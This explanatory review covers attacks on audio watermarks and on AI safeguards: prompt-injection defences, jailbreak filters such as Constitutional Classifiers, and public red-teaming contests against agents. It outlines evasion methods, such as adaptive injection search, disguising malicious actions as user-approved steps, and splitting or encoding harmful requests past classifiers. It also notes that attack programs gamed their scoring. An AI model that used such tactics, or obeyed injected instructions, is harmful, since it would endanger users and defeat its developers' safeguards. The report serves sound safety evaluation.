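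Kumara tried this on ten schemes, using 100 four-second clips of speech, singing and music for each. Three of them, WavMark, SilentCipher and audiowmark, lost their messages while the sound quality stayed high. In AudioSeal, 88% of the signal's energy was in one-sixteenth of the spectrum, and filtering out that band cut detection to 5%. One of the attacks on SDMI's technology C had worked the same way 26 years earlier.

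Four newer schemes resisted Kumara's attacks. They tie the mark to the compact description from which a neural network rebuilds the sound, so the mark is harder to separate from the voice. But Kumara used only simple attacks that required no training, and in another experiment soon afterward, an attack worked on at least one of the four.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, tested whether software for cleaning up noisy recordings also removes watermarks. They applied six marks, including Perth, which a commercial speech generator adds by default, to 200 recordings of read speech. Conventional enhancement left nearly all the marks detectable. Programs that generate the voice afresh were far more destructive, especially when the researchers added noise first. The strongest versions cut detection to 1.5% or less for five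 of the marks, and to 6.5–8% for AlignMark, one of the four that had resisted Kumara.

Removing the mark slightly changed the speaker's voice. That matters little to someone spreading a fake news bulletin, but it could matter to a fraudster who needs to sound like a particular person. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more targeted attack that needs no queries and no marked examples. The attack removed marks in 92% of attempts on one collection of speech and 96% on another.

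There is less evidence on music. Kumara's attacks worked on songs as well as speech, except in one case where the filter audibly removed part of the music. MusicMark may be harder to remove because the model adds the watermark as it generates the piece. Yun and colleagues argue that this also prevents a common evasion, which is to run a generator without the marking step. But they trained and tested MusicMark against resynthesis and cover songs, so its good results there are only for attacks they had foreseen.

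### What a removable mark is still good for

Defenders of watermarks reply that most people will never try to remove one. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's watermark, SynthID, is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, which are common when people share images online. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google began letting users turn off the visible label on AI images but kept the invisible watermark, so people who turn off the label because they dislike how it looks still produce watermarked images.

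Demand for removing a watermark also doesn't show that it can be removed. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text by slightly shifting word choice, without hidden characters, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Removal tools appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) notes that many of them only strip metadata or hidden characters, which would leave this watermark untouched. Nobody could check whether any of the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released a detector.

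This reply is right about ordinary use, but how useful a missing mark is as evidence depends on how many people strip it. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are AI-generated, every generator marks its output, and 5% of users strip the mark. An unmarked picture then has about a 5% chance of being AI-generated. If the collection instead comes from a political smear campaign, where half the pictures are still AI-generated but 95% of the people using AI strip the mark, the chance is about 49%, barely below the 50% chance before the viewer checked for a mark.

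People can also remove a watermark by accident. A podcaster might do so by cleaning up a synthetic voice with an enhancement program. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the most powerful of these programs almost completely removed five of the six speech watermarks, even without added noise.

Finding a mark is better evidence, but somebody could add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gesny and Giboulot warn that copying a neural mark becomes trivial once its detector is public. The EU's Code encourages companies to let outsiders check for marks, because marks are of little use if nobody can read them. It also allows companies to restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts. Its stated reason is that text watermarks are less reliable, not that attackers could use the detector as an oracle.

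## Do AI safeguards that pass fixed tests hold up against deliberate attack?

Most of the safeguards that researchers have seriously attacked did not hold up. Many had blocked nearly every attack on a fixed list, then failed when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Defences that limit what an AI system can do, without having to recognise an attack, have done better so far, but few people have tried hard to break them.

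### Watermark detectors and classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless requests. A watermark detector is a classifier with two categories, marked and unmarked. In *Fraternal Twins*, Erwin Quiring, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck write the attacker's problem in the same form for both:

find the smallest change t for which f(x + t) = y*.

Here x is the file the attacker starts with, f is the program's decision, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. For a watermark, x is a marked picture and y* is "no mark". For a program that reads handwriting, x might be a handwritten 5 and y* might be "8". In both cases, the attacker looks for the nearest point on the other side of a boundary, as Westfeld did in BOWS.

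The three researchers matched two attacks on classifiers with two attacks on watermarks. Evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, corresponds to removing a watermark with the help of an oracle. Model extraction, in which an attacker queries a classifier enough to copy it, corresponds to estimating a watermark's secret pattern. They also applied a defence from each field to the other, hindering model extraction with a watermarking defence that keeps track of earlier queries and blocking an oracle attack on a watermark with a machine-learning defence that combines varied classifiers.

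The two fields had developed these attacks separately. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (*SurFree*, 2020) point out that HopSkipJump, then a new query attack on image classifiers, is "very similar" to the older blind sensitivity attack on watermarks. They trace its ingredients to watermarking papers from 1997. One of the first such attacks on image classifiers took about a million queries per picture. Maho and colleagues designed SurFree for budgets of around a thousand.

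The comparison with watermarks is weaker for chatbots. Someone removing a watermark has to preserve the picture, whereas a jailbreak can be any text that works, which gives the attacker more freedom. But text is harder to search. A program can change a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a word entirely, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a model. We can therefore use the geometry of watermarks to predict what might happen to AI safeguards, but we need experiments to test those predictions.

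### Broken defences for image classifiers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that leading conferences regularly published defences to protect image classifiers against altered pictures, and that other researchers then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. Researchers broke more defences in papers published in 2018 and 2020.

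The attacks took little effort. A researcher would study the defence and write code tailored to it to find the altered pictures. A common method, projected gradient descent, uses the same pixel-by-pixel calculation that works against neural watermarks, while keeping the total change within a limit. It worked far better than a person could by hand.

Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not protect it from new alterations. Searching for a new attack on the current classifier at every training step worked better, but only against the kinds of alterations covered by the search.

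### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers of language-model defences had overlooked this history. Developers usually tested a defence on a list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some ran general-purpose attack programs, but with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence. The team attacked 12 recent defences, using the method it thought most likely to work against each. In their original tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

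| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions about what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
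| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

All the attacks followed the same cycle of proposing some text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. The team used four versions:

- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internals which changes of wording should help. The team used it only on RPO.
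- A reinforcement-learning attack trains one language model to attack another by rewarding its successes.
- A search attack has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another grades them, for up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people attacked by hand in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

MELON is a defence that looks for prompt injections by running an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the material rather than the user. Keeping this design secret gave only a little protection. The search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one model without a description of the defence. When the researchers added a description, the attack adapted by producing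 injections that took effect only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Prompt Sandwiching failed for a different reason. It repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. Repeating the request did not stop attacks that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

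People did better than the programs. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search attack had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

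The programs also sometimes exploited the scoring. One found that repeating a word many times makes a model likely to echo it, and used this to get a high score that showed nothing about the defence. The BOWS entrant who swapped in a different photograph of the church had exploited his contest's scoring in much the same way. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

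### From 1% to 99%

Spotlighting marks trusted and untrusted text differently so that a model can tell its user's instructions from everything else. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads material that may contain injections. The fixed test used one standard attack template, while the adaptive test used the search attack on 80 scenarios.

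| Model | No defence, fixed test | No defence, adaptive | Spotlighting, fixed test | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

The lowest non-zero rate with Spotlighting, 1%, is for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. There is little reason to credit Spotlighting for the 1%, because it barely lowered the fixed-test rate on Gemini and lowered it only modestly on Llama. Out of 80 scenarios, 1% is about one success and 99% is about 79. Half of the successful searches took 37 queries or fewer.

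Some of the gap comes simply from having more tries. The template gets one attempt at each scenario, while the search gets up to 800. If every attempt had a separate 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 37 attempts would be

1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 31%,

and in 800 attempts it would be over 99.9%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep trying.

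However, real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts alone do not break the harder ones quickly.

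GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the overall pattern. Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on this model from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues concluded that prompting defences added no robustness. They believed a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. The search attack's results varied a lot from run to run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

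The team aimed to show that the original tests were misleading. It did not present its figures as a ranking, since it used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard (71%) than against Spotlighting (99%), but with PIGuard switched on, the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless material will also block some attacks, but few customers would accept losing that much ordinary work.

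### How large the gap was in 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement since then in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected prompt injections, mostly from live websites, and tested them on seven models acting as web-browsing agents, using the same 1,024 tasks for each model. If the original injection failed, a program revised it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all.

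| Model | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

For GPT-5.5, the number of tasks rose from five to 668. The fixed test also ranked the models in the wrong order. Kimi K2 tied for second place on the original injections but came last after the injections were revised, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from fourth to first. A company that chose a model by its fixed-test score could have picked one of the easiest to attack.

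Revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when the goal was to change its answer, but only 8% of the time when the goal was to change something in an application, such as a file or message. Chen and colleagues also found that models followed injections they could recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately.

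*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller gap between the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defence. On one small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Over two models, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points. These figures are less reliable because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

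The researchers attribute the gap to what the defences check. The defences they studied judge whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker controls that text and can reword it without changing what it asks for. The researchers propose checking instead whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot edit.

They also found that training on adaptive attacks can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. An attacking program tends to settle on the first trick that works and produce many versions of it. After they trained a model on such examples, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their own defence, which trains on a wider variety of tricks, kept the success rates of six kinds of adaptive attack below 10%. They ran those attacks themselves, so outsiders with a reason to break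 the defence still need to test it.

A high success rate for adaptive attacks does not always mean that the defences did much better on fixed tests. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as sign-in requests, whose buttons led to an attacker's page or download. With up to ten rounds of revision, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. But most of the defences had already failed against the unrevised pages, which succeeded 78% and 81% of the time, respectively, averaged across the defences.

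SnapGuard, by contrast, cut the success rate of the fixed pages to 15.9% for agents that receive the list, but revised pages succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check of each page's visual complexity, which many of the test pages failed because they had plain borders. SnapGuard had done well on the fixed pages largely because of their appearance, which an attacker can change.

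Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. It stopped all of them, but it raised false alarms on up to 77% of harmless pop-ups, compared with 1% before. The success rates they report for the original detector match those for the fixed pages, so the retrained version was apparently tested only on fixed pages too, not against an attacker who could adapt to it.

An adaptive attack can do worse than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, sometimes had a lower attack success rate than a standard template. This happened mostly with weak defences, where a blunt command worked better than a subtle one. The benchmark also required every injection to be new, so it could not reuse the template. A low success rate for an adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the attack was poor.

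### Is an attacker with unlimited resources realistic?

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume a capable opponent, so that a test measures the defence's strength and not the attacker's weakness. A developer could reasonably object that almost any defence will fail against an attacker with unlimited time and computing power, and that few real attackers have such resources. Some systems, such as good ciphers, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can perform, but a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day does not have that kind of security.

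The attacks also took far fewer queries than this argument requires. On AgentDojo, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Westfeld had needed about 100,000 per picture to get his best results in BOWS.

The attacker's query budget does matter for the strongest recent models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fixed injection tests had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They built 100 new scenarios in which a group of cooperating AI agents tried to make a model take an irrelevant action, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, but only 66% when they had 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted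 in 1% at the full budget.

The attacker's skill also mattered. Those results came with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, but the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded when it attacked Argon with 150 queries. The objection is therefore partly right, because a defence that stops all but the best-equipped attackers prevents real harm. But that protection may not last, since models as capable as today's best attacker may soon be common.

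These figures probably overstate the danger to users because the irrelevant actions were harmless, which gave a model less reason to be suspicious than if someone had asked it to steal a password. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models, which leaves the danger to users uncertain. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That test used a different attacking model and malicious goals that were easier to recognise, so it does not show how much the defences contributed.

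One skilled attacker could also do the searching and let others reuse the results. Zhang and colleagues took pages they had optimised against one agent and tried them unchanged on two others. The pages still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

### Restricting actions from outside the model

Database engineers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and websites passed them to the database as if they were part of the site's own instructions. Narisetty and colleagues recount that the lasting solution was to fix the structure of each command before adding the user's text, rather than to get better at spotting malicious text. The database then could not mistake what the user had typed for an instruction.

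A language model has no such dividing line, because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of words. Some newer defences therefore restrict what the model can do without limiting what it can read. Progent, for example, checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules about which tools it may use and how. An injection may cause the model to attempt to send an email, but Progent will block the email if the rules forbid it.

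Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material. Their attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injection arrives after the plan is fixed. The researchers also noted that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested the defence Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, running each test three times. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. They then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, a language model that can loosen the rules as the agent works. This attack disguised the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

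This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers wrote a single attack by hand without optimising it, and they suspect that its polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey in the first place. In one of the three task groups, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers also work for a company that builds tools on this kind of defence, although they are open about these limits. Progent's developers had earlier reported similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

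The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and it required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could make chatbots leak protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, though the strongest lasted for 247 to 277 rounds of attack. A simpler check outside the model, a filter on its output, let no protected information through in 15,000 attacks.

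Outside controls work best when a developer can state in advance what must not happen. That is difficult when a user wants an agent to act on what it reads, for instance by adding any meeting request in an email to a calendar. The agent then needs permission to do what an attacker might ask for. Rules about actions also cannot stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading, or a jailbreak that only aims to make the model write something harmful.

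## What have public challenges against AI safeguards found?

Contestants have broken most of the AI safeguards that developers opened to public challenge, including all 22 models in a 2025 contest for AI agents. The strongest filters took thousands of hours of testing to fully break. Newer versions cost far less to run. They also seem harder to break, though the evidence for this is weaker than the hours of testing suggest.

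The most thoroughly documented tests are of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How a filter learns from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English about what the model may and may not discuss. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for the public, the example is that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), explains how the team turned such rules into filters:

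1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the rules, harmless topics included, and then answers them.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, adding many ordinary questions so that the classifiers learn what to let through.

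The input classifier checks what the user types, and the output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. But the training covers only attacks that a person or program has already produced, so Anthropic invited people to look for others.

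### An invited bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic asked contestants for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a single answer would be of little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon, who would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell good answers from bad ones.

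| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least the first question |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight |
| What entrants knew | How the filters were arranged | The same, from the published paper |
| Feedback | One retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
| Time allowed | Two months | Seven days |
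| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

These were better conditions than SDMI's entrants had, since SDMI explained neither its watermarks nor its rejections.

In the bounty, a program graded each answer against a checklist of technical details that an unprotected model usually gives. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

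Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading checklist than by getting past the filters. Some entrants got very long replies that earned points just for their length. Others reworded a question until it sounded innocent and earned points for general chemistry. The researchers concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system.

One report at first appeared to answer everything, because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output. The researchers did not count it, since the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would have benefited from the extra tokens.

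How much are partial answers worth to an attacker? The most successful entrant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needed ten such answers, and each came independently with a probability of 0.6, the chance of getting all ten would be

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind to argue that the filters could make a long project far harder. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. The easiest question in the bounty was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four, so a project's difficulty depends heavily on which answers the attacker needs.

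In the public demonstration, however, which covered chemical weapons, four entrants passed all eight questions, and they did so only on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, the filters would have been unbroken at the end, just as the BOWS watermark would have been if that contest had lasted only three weeks.

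Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Entrants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weakness. Both points are reasonable, but a criminal would have had more than seven days.

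The demonstration produced a break and the bounty did not, but it is hard to say why. The demonstration had faster feedback and fewer questions. The bounty's filters were also much stricter, so strict that no company could have sold a product with them.

### The price of a strict filter

The filters in the bounty would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a cheaper version focused on chemical weapons, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

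This version blocked more than 95% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the test was static. When the paper came out, the evidence that the filters could resist determined people and the evidence that customers could tolerate them came from different systems. The demonstration was therefore a valuable addition, even though participants eventually broke the filters.

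*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Further testing of the older design had exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or they could get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the older output classifier did not receive.

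Such tricks also make the model's answers worse, much as removing a watermark damages the picture. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but under two attacks of this type it answered only 32.3% and 49% correctly. The researchers still worried that somebody would find a version that did less harm to the answers.

To fix this, the team built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It worked better but needed 50% more computing than the older pair. The team then reduced the computing needed by screening in two stages. In the final version, a probe checks every conversation with a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing, which adds almost no computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

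In the table, a serious break is an attack that got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
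| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version needs less than a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. It would refuse about one request in 2,000, based on a month in which the team ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything.

The gain in security is less certain. Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, but it received only 198,000 queries, far fewer than the older system. At the older system's rate of serious breaks, that many queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because a few talented people find most of the breaks and may not have taken part in every test.

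A bounty can miss a weakness even after more than half a million queries. Entrants in the bounty for the two-stage system found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Larger rewards might encourage entrants to look for stronger jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues noted that the first bounty paid for answers with only half the usual detail, which gave entrants little reason to look further. In a later bounty on an unreleased system, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

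### A bypass outside the contest's definition

In June 2026, a much smaller break had more serious consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters against cyberattacks as well as weapons. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) reports that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers could get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

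Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company says the researchers had only entered a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution.

This may well be right, but the bounty could not have settled it, because it tested whether one method could unlock a whole field, while the government reacted to a method that unlocked a few tasks. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets a 0. An agreed scale would help, though Anthropic has an interest in how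 others judge its failures.

Anthropic also trained a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the filter would block new ones. The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests.

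Refusal rates can understate this sort of side effect. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable with strict filters and Mythos with fewer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks.

### 1.8 million attacks on AI agents

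The Constitutional Classifiers tests covered one company's chatbot. A contest on Gray Swan's Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and tested agents from many companies. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' research paper, describes 44 simulated jobs in which agents had tools and rules to follow. In one, a shopping agent had the information that its user was 14, so it was not allowed to buy a gun.

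Entrants did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. They could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, and they saw its responses immediately. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a specified rule. Automated judges made the first decision, and entrants could appeal to human experts. The organisers added new tasks each week and awarded $171,800 in prizes.

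Nearly 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, but that was only about 3.4% of the total. Contestants broke every model repeatedly, on every type of task. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%.

The count of broken models sounds alarming and the success rate sounds reassuring, but they answer different questions. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly over every combination of model and task, each combination would have received about 1,860. A safeguard that failed just once in a thousand independent attempts would then have had an 84% chance of failing at least once:

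1 − 0.999¹⁸⁶⁰ ≈ 84%.

With that much effort, attackers will break almost any imperfect model. The number of broken models shows that none of them was safe against a large crowd, but it doesn't show which would have lasted longest against only a few attackers.

Attackers needed about 68 attempts per success on the toughest model and 15 on the weakest. But the success rate also depends on who was attacking and when. Beginners' failures lower it, while people who reuse a trick that already works raise it. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it was because it joined late, when entrants had already practised for weeks.

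A low average success rate can also hide a type of attack that works much more often. The organisers report average success rates of 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct requests. They must have calculated these averages differently from the figures for whole models, since the combined average of 12.7% is higher than any model's overall rate. Even so, the gap between the two types is wide enough to matter to a company whose agent reads email from strangers.

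Once somebody has found a good attack, others need far fewer attempts. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With a single query, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models broke the rules on nearly all the tasks. Attacks that worked on more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, and larger or more capable models were not consistently safer. The organisers concluded that agents need defences beyond the model's own judgement.

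### Contests since then

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 puzzles. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory puzzle and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. They counted players as active only after a first success, which inflates the 98%. The 34% is a share of all active players, including those who never tried the final puzzle; of the 170 who did try it, 74 (44%) solved it. The layered defences clearly reduced the number of successful attackers, but not by enough if a single one can cause harm.

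Gray Swan opened its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize fund from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week until 2 November.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the work had become much harder since the first Arena contest in September 2024, when skilled entrants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have become more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge. Fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. This is partly good news, because would-be criminals face the same difficulty, but it also means that a safeguard's survival in a contest may reflect a shortage of good attackers.

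Attacks from these contests are reused to test later models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 of them. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would get past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These single-attempt figures are mainly useful for comparing models.

Researchers can also compare models by the cost of breaking them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a test by specialists, not a public contest, but it avoids the problem of entrants concentrating on some targets and ignoring others.

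### Watching for patterns across many queries

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten filters that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. The institute warned that improving the filters might not be enough, because a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect repeated attempts. It recommended that developers also look for suspicious patterns across their traffic.

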